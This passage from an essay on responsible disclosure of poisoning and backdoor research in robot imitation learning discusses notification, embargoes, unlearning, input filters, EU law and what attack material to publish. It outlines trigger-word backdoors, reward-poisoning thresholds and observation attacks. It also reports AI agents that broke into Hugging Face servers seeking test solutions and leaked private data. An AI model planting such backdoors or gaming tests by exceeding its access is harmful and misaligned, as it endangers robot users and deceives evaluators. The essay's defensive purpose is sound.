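| | Robot makers | Choose their data carefully and limit the robot's force and speed |
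| | Operators | Keep people out of reach and watch for odd failures |
| Poisoned dataset or model in circulation | The host | Take it down and warn people who downloaded it |
| | Anyone who merged it or trained on it | Remove the bad episodes and retrain |
| | Operators | Stop using the affected model |

Most laboratory studies of poisoning find weaknesses in the learning method. Bühler and Schutera disabled a robot arm that ran smolVLA, but smolVLA's developers couldn't have fixed this by correcting their code, since the model learned from its recordings as they intended. Telling them would still be sensible, because they choose the data for the base model, but it wouldn't reach everyone who trains a different model on the same community recordings.

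Koch and colleagues sort the people responsible for a software flaw into four groups: the supplier of a faulty component, the developer who builds it into a product, the platform that distributes the product, and government authorities. For pooled demonstrations, the supplier is the contributor, the developer is the base model's developer or the robot's maker, and the platform is the hub. But the contributor may be the attacker, in which case reporting the flaw to them privately would be a mistake. One dataset may also have hundreds of downstream developers, many of them unknown to the hub.

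A researcher who doesn't know whom to tell should probably start with the dataset host, which can act on more copies at once than anyone else. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.4.0* introduced a tool for deleting chosen episodes from a dataset. Version 0.6.0 added a model that scores how well the robot in a recording carries out its instruction, and Hugging Face suggests using such scores to inspect the quality of datasets. A host could try running this model on new uploads. It might well catch recordings in which the arm does nothing useful, though its developers didn't design it to detect sabotage.

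Other features make a recall harder. The tool that deletes episodes can also merge datasets, and a newer tool that adds written annotations can save its output as a new dataset. After a few such steps, the bad episodes are in datasets with different names and owners, and a host can trace them only if each dataset records where its episodes came from.

The three kinds of finding also call for different embargoes. With an ordinary vulnerability, secrecy gives the maker time to write a patch. With a poisoned dataset already in circulation, the attacker knows about it and the victims don't, so naming the dataset publicly as soon as the host has taken it down mostly helps the victims. Publishing the trigger, however, would let other people set off the backdoor in robots that are still running. With a weakness in a learning method, a short embargo gives hosts and maintainers time to add some checks,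 but an embargo that lasts until the weakness is gone could last forever.

### Notifications with and without a fix

After their web-scale poisoning study, Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the affected datasets about the expired domains. This led the maintainers of several datasets to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the image has since changed, its hash no longer matches the published one, and the downloader can reject it. However, the check also rejects images that their owners have innocently resized or compressed.

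This worked because the datasets had maintainers and the problem was in how they distributed the images. A tiny share of bad images can still plant a backdoor, and a hash can't detect an image that was already bad when the maintainers added it to the list. Robot recordings mostly have this second problem, because contributors upload the files themselves. A poisoned recording would pass a hash check as long as it hadn't changed since it was uploaded.

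*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen published defences against test-time attacks. Before submitting the paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each defence and offered to share code or examples so that the team could check the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth never replied. Tramèr and colleagues then released code for every attack.

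They described this as being in the spirit of responsible disclosure, but the notice mainly gave those best placed to spot a mistake a chance to object. The people notified were researchers, not companies running the defences in products, and nobody was going to patch the defences during an embargo. Twelve acknowledgements from people with every reason to find fault make the results much more credible. Anyone who breaks a published defence against poisoned demonstrations should give the same notice, but should also tell the people who rely on the defence.

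A public notice can also cover a method. In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors coordinate disclosure, issued a vulnerability note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the input to such a classifier can make it give wrong answers. The note applied to much of the machine learning in use. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution, so it recommended layers of other protection.

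A note like this gives people something official to cite when they ask a supplier about the problem. But it sets no deadline for any particular company, and a warning that applies to nearly everyone is easy to ignore. A note about poisoned demonstrations would probably do more good if it were addressed to a small group with something specific to do, such as hubs that accept robot recordings from anonymous accounts.

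### What counts as fixing a trained policy

The surest way to fix a poisoned policy is to retrain it without the bad recordings, because it has no faulty line of code to replace. Retraining requires knowing which recordings are bad, still having the good ones, and paying for the training. Someone who only downloaded the finished model may not meet any of these requirements.

It would be cheaper to edit the trained policy so that it behaves as if it had never seen the bad recordings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, tested how well this works on a robot arm that moves a cup. They had 130 demonstrations, of which 30 taught the arm to let go in the wrong place and topple the target. They trained two policies on all 130, a fairly small one called ACT, from scratch, and a model called π0.5 with about three billion parameters,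 by adapting an existing base. Then they tried several remedies and gave each resulting policy 20 attempts:

| Policy | ACT successes | π0.5 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Retrained without the 30 bad ones | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Edited towards correct movements where the bad ones went wrong | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Trained a little more on the good ones | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
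| Trained to fit the bad ones less well | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The edited ACT policy succeeds nearly as often as the retrained one. The researchers then ran a membership test, which uses a policy's errors to infer which demonstrations it was trained on. The score is roughly the chance that the test ranks a removed demonstration as more likely to have been used in training than a comparable one that never was, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The retrained policy scored 0.639, which the researchers attribute to chance in a small sample. The edited policy scored 1.000, the same as before the edit.

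The edit had worked on the moments when the bad demonstrations went wrong, which made up only 8.6% of their frames. The policy still fitted much of the remaining frames unusually closely, and the test averages over whole demonstrations.

A detectable trace of a demonstration isn't dangerous in itself, because a policy can learn from a demonstration without ever repeating its mistake. Li, Zhang and colleagues found a more worrying sign when they compared how the edited policy and one retrained without the bad demonstrations would move in the same situations, focusing on the moments when those demonstrations went wrong. The edit restored the robot's success, but by their main measure it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original policy and the retrained one.

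In one series of runs, trying to remove the trace directly by training ACT to fit the bad demonstrations less well brought the membership score down to 0.650, about the same as the retrained policy's, but its movements got further from the retrained policy's. A company that reported only the membership score could therefore claim to have removed the bad demonstrations when the robot's behaviour had got worse. With two other copies of ACT, the same procedure left higher scores of 0.863 and 0.913.

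These results don't transfer directly to backdoors, because the bad demonstrations had no trigger and the researchers knew exactly which 30 to remove. They also tested the policies one after another rather than in mixed order, so changes in the equipment over time could have affected the comparison. If anything, it would be harder to confirm that a backdoor had been fixed, because attempts without the trigger give almost no evidence about it. Even with the trigger present, 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%, since a policy with that rate would still succeed in all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$).

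The other option is to leave the policy unchanged and clean its input. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, built a filter called Bera that does this for visual triggers. It compares each patch of the camera image with patches from successful, clean runs and looks for unusual ones that receive a lot of the model's attention. It blanks out those patches, uses a second network to fill in the gaps, and passes the repainted image to the model.

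The researchers tested Bera on two vision-language-action models and four tasks, using a visible pattern as the trigger and running 30 trials for each measurement. On OpenVLA, the attack succeeded in 90% to 97% of trials without a defence, 43% to 63% with the best earlier defence overall, and 3% to 7% with Bera. Bera lowered ordinary performance by at most about three percentage points. On DexGraspVLA, the robot did its proper task in 74% of trials with the trigger in view, compared with 86% without it. An operator would probably accept that for a robot that stacks boxes, at least until a retrained model was ready.

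Bera leaves the backdoor in the model, so the backdoor works again if someone switches the filter off or copies the model without it. The filter only cleans images, so it wouldn't stop an attack triggered by a word in the instruction, as in Bühler and Schutera's, or by the arm's starting position, as in Guo and colleagues'. It also did less well when the trigger was an everyday object that fit the scene. Bera's developers leave testing against varied attack strategies to future work. There is good reason to wait for those tests, because Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had already withstood attacks that their own designers had tailored to them.

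A disclosure deadline is hard to set because some fixes take much longer than others. A hub can remove a dataset in a day, and someone with a few hundred recordings can retrain a policy fairly quickly. A base model's developer may need much longer. Everyone who adapted that model to their own robot then has to repeat the adaptation, and nobody can say when the last of them will finish. A fixed period such as the Zero Day Initiative's 120 days still makes sense for the hub and the base model's developer, who can do something useful in that time, but its end doesn't mean that users are safe.

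### Better ways to report flaws in AI

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argue that systems for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security. They want standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a system for sending each report to everyone it might concern.

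The last proposal would help most with poisoned demonstrations. A researcher who finds a weakness has to guess which hubs, model developers and robot makers to contact, and each of them may assume that another is dealing with it. A shared system could send one report to all of them. For a poisoned dataset, the reporter would need to name the exact version and episodes, list any collections known to include them and any models known to have been trained on them, and say whether they know the trigger. Hubs would have to keep better records before anyone could list those collections and models reliably.

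The proposals mainly concern companies that provide general-purpose AI, which have staff to read the reports. A volunteer who maintains a collection of hobbyists' recordings has no such staff, and many speculative reports could easily discourage them. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could check reports before passing them on.

### Legal protection for researchers

A *safe harbour* is a promise, made in law or by a company, not to pursue researchers who follow certain rules. According to *Policy Pulse*, good-faith security researchers in the United States have no safe harbour in statute and depend on how prosecutors choose to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against breaking into computers. The newsletter contrasts this with a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that lets approved private firms carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups but offers researchers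 nothing. The comparison is an advocate's, but the point about prosecutors' discretion is fair, since a later administration could apply the law differently. Some governments are considering firmer protection. Latvia, for instance, held a public consultation in August on adding a safe harbour for researchers to its cybersecurity law.

A researcher who poisons a private copy of a public dataset and trains a model at home hardly needs a safe harbour, because they haven't entered anyone else's computer. The risk rises if they upload test data to a hub to see whether its screening works, or attack a training service they have rented, because either may break the terms of service even if it does no damage.

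A hub can reduce this risk by publishing rules for tests and promising not to sue anyone who follows them. But its promise doesn't bind prosecutors, or a company whose robot failed because it trained on the test data.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required some companies to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. *Policy Pulse* lists the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and 14 days for a final report.

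These duties apply to manufacturers of products with digital elements sold in the EU, which include most software and most machines that contain it. Cars and medical devices are largely outside the Act because they have their own rules. Organisations that support open-source software without selling it have lighter duties. The Act doesn't require independent researchers to report anything, but they can report voluntarily.

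The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor in the model that controls a warehouse robot would probably qualify, since the model is part of the product's software. If the manufacturer had reliable evidence that somebody had used the backdoor to stop the robot, it would then have to report the backdoor.

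The Act's reporting duty probably doesn't cover a poisoned training set on a public hub. Free recordings from a hobbyist don't look much like a product on the market, and there is no active exploitation to report until somebody exploits a flaw in an actual product. A laboratory finding about behavioural cloning doesn't trigger the duty either. The Act therefore applies mostly after the poisoned recordings have reached a commercial robot and an attacker has used them. Even then, the manufacturer can report the attack only if it recognises it.

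The deadline for the final report also depends on what counts as a fix, because the 14 days run from when a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For the LeRobot flaw, that would be the release of a corrected version. For a poisoned policy, a manufacturer could cite an input filter like Bera, an edited model or a fully retrained one. Because the Act accepts mitigation, the filter might be enough to start the 14 days, even though the backdoor would still be in the robot.

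## What to release and what to hold back

After warning the people who can act on a flaw, researchers have to decide what to make public. A poisoning study produces at least eight separate outputs, and researchers can publish some and withhold others.

| Item | What a defender or replicator gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A reason to act, and an idea of how few episodes to look for | Confidence that the attack can work |
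| Threat model | A way to tell whether their own system is exposed | A list of the access they would need |
| Method | The ability to test other models and defences | Most of the design work |
| Attack code | An exact check of the result, including settings the paper leaves out | A working program to adapt |
| Poisoned episodes | Realistic material for testing a filter | Files that are ready to upload |
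| Trigger | Something specific to search for | The means to set off any backdoor that uses it |
| Poisoned model | An example for developing ways to find backdoors | A model to pass off as clean |
| Detection tool | Protection they can use immediately | A filter to practise against |

The threat model is the easiest of these to release. Without it, readers might assume that a result obtained with full access to a dataset also holds for a stranger who can make only one upload. An attacker could also work out most of the threat model anyway.

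How much a released trigger helps an attacker depends on whether it works on other models. An arbitrary trigger word is useless to anyone who hasn't planted the matching backdoor, but an optimised sample may work on models it wasn't tested on. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested web pages designed to mislead AI agents that browse the web. Pages that had succeeded against one model, Qwen, also compromised agents running two other models more than 80% of the time in all 42 set-ups. These attacks took place at test time rather than through poisoned training data, and the results exclude pages that had failed against Qwen.

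Other attacks carry over much less reliably. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to break its own rules, always worked on one model and never on another. Researchers should therefore test a trigger on several models before deciding whether to publish it.

Defenders sometimes need to know exactly what the poison was. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) taught three experimental AI coding agents to write insecure code by poisoning the practice tasks the agents used to improve themselves. After further practice on clean tasks, or on a general set of security tasks, the agents still wrote insecure code in at least 27 of 30 test solutions. Practice tasks designed with knowledge of the poison reduced this to 8 of 30 for one agent and to none for the other two, though only one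 agent lost the harmful instruction entirely. A robot policy is a different kind of system, but this result is a good reason to give hosts and model developers the full design of an attack, even if nobody else gets it.

### Ways of releasing less

Heldt and colleagues compared AI attacks and repairs, and some of their tests involved real flaws that nobody had fixed yet. They held back the names of the programs, the exploit instructions, the repairs and the raw logs of the agents' actions, pending coordinated disclosure. This kind of *delay* works best when a definite event, such as the release of a patch, will end it. For a weakness in a learning method, researchers should set a release date instead.

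In the meantime, Heldt and colleagues published *aggregate results*, which consist of anonymised outcomes and the scripts that turn them into the paper's tables. They also replaced the names of some types of flaw with group numbers. Readers can check the arithmetic but can't rerun the attacks or judge whether the scoring was fair, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits replication.

They also offer access on request, under safeguards, to researchers who want to reproduce the work in full. They held back some material partly to prevent misuse, but also because AI models might learn published solutions and recall them in later tests, which would make the tests worthless. A public collection of poisoned episodes could lose its value in a similar way, because developers would tune their filters to those particular episodes.

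With *release to vetted researchers*, an organisation approves people once and then gives them continuing access. AI companies do something similar with their models. Heldt and colleagues, for instance, ran some of their tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, the company's cyber-access programme. A dataset host could give approved filter developers the same kind of access to a library of poisoned episodes.

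The last option is to release *a defence with the attack, or before it*. Le Mercier and colleagues released their attack code and developed their detector in a companion paper. The attack paper describes the signal inside the model that the detector relies on, so other defenders can start from that. They say the code is for defensive research and academic study, but an attacker can ignore that. Publishing the detector first would give defenders time to install it, although a good description of a detector often reveals the attack it is meant to catch.

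Restricted material can also leak. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the solutions to a security test broke into Hugging Face's servers. Heldt and colleagues note that the agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Poisoned episodes that researchers keep in a private folder on a hub could also become public.

### Does withholding code protect anyone?

Researchers who withhold attack code usually assume that an attacker would struggle to write it, which was a fairly safe assumption until recently. In early 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against test-time attacks on image classifiers. One agent broke 75% of 24 simplified defences written for a training course, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research projects. The best agent on the real code broke 21%. In the later conference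 version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%.

When the researchers gave one of those early agents an existing paper on how to break a defence, its success rate did not improve significantly.

Agents have since become much better at turning papers into working attacks, at least for jailbreaks. Fang and colleagues built a system in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak, write the code and check it against the paper. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks, taking an average of 28 minutes each, and they succeeded on average about as often as the original papers had reported. The eight attacks that had no usable public code succeeded 85.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% in the original papers.

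In the most direct test of withholding code, Fang and colleagues had the system rebuild five attacks whose code was public, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% reported in the original papers. Withholding the code would therefore have reduced the attacks' success but not prevented it.

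Code helped much more with complex attacks than with simple ones. It added about 5 percentage points for two of the five attacks, which were relatively simple, and 49 points for the one that gained most, which needed much more supporting code. The researchers chose some of the five because their rebuilt versions had most outperformed the originals, so the average benefit of code may be smaller for a typical attack. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes are probably closer to the simple attacks, and the optimised trigger objects of Huang, Chen and colleagues to the complex ones. If so, withholding code would protect people more in the case of the trigger objects.

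Attackers may be able to devise an attack without reading a paper. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised more effective attacks on language models than any of the roughly 30 existing methods in the comparison. It defends publication with the common argument that attackers would find the flaws anyway, and capable agents do make that more likely.

Heldt and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that publication still matters. Their agents successfully attacked most of the publicly known flaws, but in the five environments without public solutions, average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 out of 1. The tasks also differed in difficulty and scoring, and the researchers warn that the comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

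Withholding code hinders honest researchers, but perhaps less than they think, since a lot of released code doesn't run. Code helps replicators most if somebody maintains it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 211 defence papers that had public code and got the code for only 46 working. They gave up on most of the others after a few hours each, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

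### Skill, time and access

Attackers still need skill, time and access to the target, but skill is becoming less of a barrier. In *Robot Visions* (2026), researchers used AI-written code to build a tool that defeats reCAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep bots out. They also made a version that needs only prompts, and concluded that attackers no longer need programming expertise. But they knew what to ask for and how to tell whether it worked, so an untrained person might do considerably worse.

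Roesner and Kohno gave an AI coding tool a list of the general features that had made their attack work. It suggested further attacks, two of which at least partly succeeded against all three agents. A summary of lessons learned can therefore help an attacker even without code. But most of Roesner and Kohno's first five ideas achieved little, and for one of the three agents they had to rewrite part of its internal instructions, which a real attacker couldn't have done.

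Time is a bigger obstacle to attacking robots than to attacking chatbots. An AI agent can try a jailbreak in seconds, but someone who poisons demonstrations has to train a policy and run it, preferably on a real arm, to find out whether the attack works. They could test it in simulation first, but an attack that works there might fail on hardware.

An attacker's biggest obstacle is probably getting a developer to train on their episodes. The code is of little use without that access, and withholding it doesn't make access harder to get. Attackers who have access may well manage without the code, so for a simple attack, withholding it delays them briefly at most. The delay is worthwhile if a dataset host uses it to build a filter.

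### Keeping poisoned episodes out of other people's training runs

A collection script can download a dataset without anyone reading the warning on its page, so researchers who share poisoned episodes should make the files hard to use without a person noticing that they are poisoned. They can put the episodes in a password-protected archive and print the password next to the warning, which blocks ordinary collection scripts while still letting people open the archive easily. They can host the archive somewhere other than the hub where people look for robot data. They can also put a warning in each episode's own record, which has some chance of surviving if somebody merges the dataset with others.

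Publishing a hash of each poisoned file would let hubs and curators block exact copies without storing the files. It wouldn't catch a copy that somebody had recompressed or cut into shorter clips. Researchers could instead publish only a list of changes to make to a public dataset. This removes the risk of poisoned files spreading by accident, but it also gives attackers instructions for the attack.

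### Attacks learned from clean demonstrations

Even recordings that nobody has tampered with can help an attacker. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a test-time attack, rather than poisoning, against controllers that had learned to do a task while staying within safety limits. The attacker knew only what 20 recordings of safe behaviour revealed about a controller. From these and practice in a similar environment, the attacker built a stand-in for the controller, a model of how the controller's actions would change what it sensed next, and a score for how far a situation departed from safe behaviour. The attacker then used all three to work out small changes to the real controller's sensor readings.

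In one simulated driving task, the controller normally broke its safety limit about once per 300-step drive. Under the strongest attack in the main comparison, it did so about 125 times. Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of the 20 runs without an attack.

An attacker doesn't need recordings from the target. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different controller doing the same task, the attack typically did about as much damage as with the target's own. A laboratory that keeps its demonstrations private therefore gains little if other people have published similar ones. Withholding demonstrations makes more sense when the machine or task is unusual.

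Spoiling the demonstrations before release didn't work reliably either. Fan and colleagues tried adding noise and mixing in random behaviour. Depending on the task and the size of the attack, the damage fell to as little as 15% of its previous level or rose 25-fold. The spoiled demonstrations were also sometimes much worse for honest users training robots on them.

The attacker still needs to tamper with the robot's sensor data while it runs, and to practise in an environment that matches the task. Fan and colleagues did not test controllers that work directly from camera images or follow language instructions, as vision-language-action models do. These results support protecting the connection between a robot's sensors and its controller, and being cautious about releasing a detailed simulator of a sensitive site along with the recordings made there. They don't justify closing the pools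 of shared recordings, given how much robotics depends on them.

### A worked example

Suppose three university researchers find that altering four of 300 training episodes makes a popular robot-arm model freeze whenever its instruction contains a certain word. They have tested this only on their own arm. They have told the main dataset host and the model's developer, who asked for 90 days to prepare.

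The researchers should publish the finding after the 90 days, including the exact number of episodes and trials. A host needs to know whether to look for batches of four or 400. Writing "a small number" instead of "four" might make the attack sound less tempting, but an attacker could find the number with a few training runs. The researchers should also publish the whole threat model and say that nobody has tested whether the host would have accepted the episodes.

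The method is harder to withhold because the attack is so simple. The researchers could disclose that the poisoned episodes pair a cue with a useless movement, so that curators know what to look for, and leave out the exact edits until the host has a filter running. Replicators could reasonably object that small details often decide whether an attack works, as Syeda and Elmahallawy found when they could not get two published attacks to work. Giving the full method to the paper's reviewers and the host would partly address this objection.

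People would probably disagree most about the code. The researchers could release the programs that train and score the arm, which are useful to everyone, and withhold the short script that edits the recordings. One of them might argue that an AI agent could recreate the script in an hour, so withholding it mainly burdens honest replicators, and that some conferences expect authors to share code. Another might reply that the most likely attacker wouldn't bother to recreate it. Waiting to release the script seems worthwhile if the host expects to have a filter in two months, but keeping it private indefinitely achieves very little if the host has no plans for one.

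The four poisoned episodes should go to the host and to people developing filters, but not onto a public hub. Other laboratories can make their own, so the loss to science is small. The trigger word can go in the paper, because it is arbitrary and, as far as the researchers know, no robot in use has a backdoor that responds to it. The researchers should be more careful about releasing an optimised object that worked on several models.

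The poisoned model is most useful to people who study how to detect backdoors. The researchers could send it to them on request, along with several clean models trained the same way, without saying which is which. Posting it on a hub would add little benefit and, as with PoisonGPT, nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

They also have a small script that flags recordings in which the arm barely moves. Releasing it before the paper would help volunteers who maintain their own collections without security staff, but attackers could also check their episodes against it. If nearly all robot data passed through one or two hosts, giving the script only to them might be better. With thousands of small collections, open release looks better, though the large hosts could keep their exact settings private.

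A group of three may not keep up with requests for access, and emails can go unanswered after students graduate. Requiring applicants to have a university address would also exclude hobbyists, who contribute many of the recordings. The group could ask the host or a university library to handle requests, and set a date when the restrictions end.

The host might also do nothing for 90 days. One researcher might then want to release everything to force it to act, while another might object that this would punish robot owners for the host's failure. They could publish the finding and the detection script on the agreed day, along with a statement that the host hadn't acted, and withhold the poisoned episodes and the editing script for a few more months.

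## Reporting how robust a learned objective is

A *robustness finding* is a measured or proven figure for how much corruption a learning method withstands, such as the four episodes in 300 that froze the hypothetical arm. A curator can use it to judge how many bad recordings the method can tolerate, but an attacker can also use it to decide how many to prepare.

A defender wants proof that no attack works below some level of corruption, while an attacker needs only one attack that works above some level. The two levels can be far apart, and neither side knows what will happen between them. Quoting one level as if it were the other can easily mislead readers.

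### Rewriting up to half of the demonstrations

In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) assume a very strong adversary, who can choose any fraction $\varepsilon$ below one half of the $N$ recorded state-action pairs and rewrite them however they like. The limit is one half because a majority of bad recordings that agreed with each other could pass for the expert's.

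Ordinary behavioural cloning minimises an average error, and a few wild values can drag an average a long way. Liu and colleagues use a median instead. They shuffle the pairs into batches of size $b$, work out the average error in each batch, and train on the batch with the middle value. (In the version with a guarantee, they compare the policy's error with that of a rival policy, batch by batch.) A bad pair can spoil only the batch it lands in. There are $N/b$ batches and $\varepsilon N$ bad pairs, so the share of spoiled batches is at most

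$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{N/b} = \varepsilon b.$$

The method requires a batch size of $b \le 1/(3\varepsilon)$, which keeps the share of spoiled batches to a third or less, so clean batches always outnumber spoiled ones. But a batch must contain at least one pair, so this rule can't hold if $\varepsilon$ is above one third. The guarantee therefore covers corruption of at most a third of the data, although the definition lets the adversary rewrite almost half.

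The guarantee limits how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is from the expert's policy $\pi_E$. With high probability, the average squared distance between them is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among and $\delta$ sets the chance that the guarantee fails. More data shrinks the first term. The second term, $\tau$, includes a part that grows with $\varepsilon$ and a part for imperfect optimisation, and more data doesn't remove either. Liu and colleagues describe their method as having nearly the same error scaling as ordinary cloning on clean data, which is true of the first term only. They also assume that the learner chooses from a finite list of policies and that the expert's exact policy is on it.

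A worked example shows how little such a bound can promise. The matching bound on lost reward is a constant times

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}+\tau},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99, that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the unknown constants are 1. With 10% corruption, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the bound is $10{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or about 3,160. But no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ in total, so a bound of 3,160 rules out nothing. It would start to mean something only once corruption fell below 0.01%.

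The method did far better than that in simulation. Liu and colleagues trained four legged robots on 60,000 pairs each and corrupted up to 20% of them. Ordinary cloning failed badly, while the robust version nearly matched the expert. But they picked the corrupted pairs at random and changed only the actions. The adversary in their definition chooses which pairs to corrupt and can change the states too.

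The guarantee also doesn't cover backdoors. It bounds the average distance between the two policies over the situations the expert encounters, and if the expert never encounters the trigger, none of those situations contain it. A policy could satisfy the bound and still make the robot freeze whenever it hears the cue word. "Withstands 20% corruption" and "fails after three bad episodes in 323" could therefore both be true of the same robot.

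### How far a reward has to move

An attacker can try to change a system's aim by altering its rewards. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who intercepts the rewards sent to a learner that improves by trial and error. The attacker may alter every reward, but each by at most $\Delta$. Because the poisoning rate can be 100%, the relevant measure of the attack is the size of each change.

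In their running example, which is small enough to work through by hand, a learner moves left or right along five positions in a row. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, reaching the right-hand end adds 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

The last move before the goal is worth $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, and the one before it is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.71$. Repeating this calculation back to the left-hand end gives a value of 0.3851 for going right from there. Walking into the wall once and then going right is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3851 = 0.2466$. The attacker has to overcome the difference of 0.1385.

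If the attacker shifts every reward by $\Delta$, the worth of an action moves by at most

$$\Delta + 0.9\Delta + 0.81\Delta + \dots = \frac{\Delta}{1-0.9} = 10\Delta.$$

The attacker can close a gap of at most $20\Delta$ by raising the value of one action and lowering the value of the other. The gap here is 0.1385, so if $\Delta$ is below $0.1385/20 \approx 0.0069$, the learner eventually settles on the right policy whatever the attacker does. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a simple attack that is guaranteed to succeed if $\Delta$ is above $\frac{1+\gamma}{2}$ times the gap, a threshold of 0.132 in this case.

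| Largest change to any one reward | What Zhang and colleagues established |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | No attack can keep the learner on the wrong policy |
| 0.0069 to 0.1 | Nothing either way |
| 0.1 | Attacks worked in experiments, though no proof covers them |
| Above 0.132 | A simple attack provably works |
| 1 | A faster attack needed about 30 steps on average |

In this toy world, a defender who can cap tampering at 0.005 is eventually safe, but one who can only cap it at 0.05 can't tell whether they are. Attacks worked at 0.1, so danger starts below the proven upper level of 0.132. That level is 19 times the proven lower one. For a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 facing a similar gap, the ratio would be 199, so the uncertain region is widest for systems that plan far ahead.

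A one-line summary of the lower bound would probably omit its conditions. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so the learner could misbehave for a long time first. The proof also assumes that the learner's step size shrinks as it learns, whereas the learner in the experiments kept a constant step size. That difference probably doesn't matter in a chain without randomness, but it might in a real machine.

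Zhang and colleagues conclude from the lower bound that rewards should be designed so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. An attacker could use the same analysis to look for decisions where the margin is small.

### A test for whether an attack is affordable

More recent theory narrows the uncertain region for *linear* decision processes, in which the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another are weighted sums of known features. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a single calculation that determines whether an attacker can push the learner towards a chosen policy with little poisoning.

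Suppose a robot arm earns one point per brick and can carry one or two bricks per trip. The learner assumes that reward is proportional to the number of bricks. An attacker wants the arm to carry one brick at a time, and would like to leave the reward for one-brick trips unchanged so that no tampering is needed once the attack has worked. But the learner infers from that unchanged reward that two bricks earn double. The attacker can reduce the reward for every two-brick trip, but the one-brick trips keep pulling the learner's estimate back up, so the attacker can never stop tampering. If the learner instead kept a separate estimate for each action, a few reduced rewards would lead it to avoid two-brick trips, and the attacker could stop.

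The calculation searches for altered rewards that keep the attacker's chosen actions at their original reward and make those actions look better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. If that margin is above zero, the total cost of the attack grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. For an attacker who has to estimate how the environment works, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove, under further conditions, that the cost grows roughly as the number of episodes to the power 3/4, so a hundred times as many episodes would raise it about 32-fold. If the margin is zero or less, the cost of any successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

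Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call problems of the second kind "intrinsically robust". The term means that an attack requires a lot of resources, but it is easy to misread as meaning that an attack is impossible. An attacker with enough money or access could still succeed.

They tried the test on three standard simulated control tasks, using a learning program to build linear approximations of each. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted vulnerability, depending on the task, and in 7% to 12% of cases where it predicted robustness. The test could label the same task vulnerable or robust depending on which approximation the program learned. It would therefore be wrong to say "the running robot is robust", because the label applies only to one approximation of the robot's task.

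Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that their characterisation may carry no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment, but in their conclusion they call intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard" in applied systems. The experiments support only the weaker claim that the test predicted the outcome well in three simulated tasks.

This robustness finding is highly dual-use because when the calculation shows that an attack is feasible, its solution is the set of altered rewards the attacker needs. A system's owner probably benefits more than an attacker from the full-knowledge version, since the owner knows the environment and can run the test first. The owner should treat the result for a particular product much like a report of a software flaw.

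### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

Corrupted actions often look like incompetence, such as the arm freezing or dropping the brick, so somebody investigates. A corrupted objective can leave the arm's skills intact. The arm might pick up every brick smoothly and set it down precisely, but ten centimetres from where the owner wants it. Or it might learn to favour speed so strongly that it crushes anything fragile.

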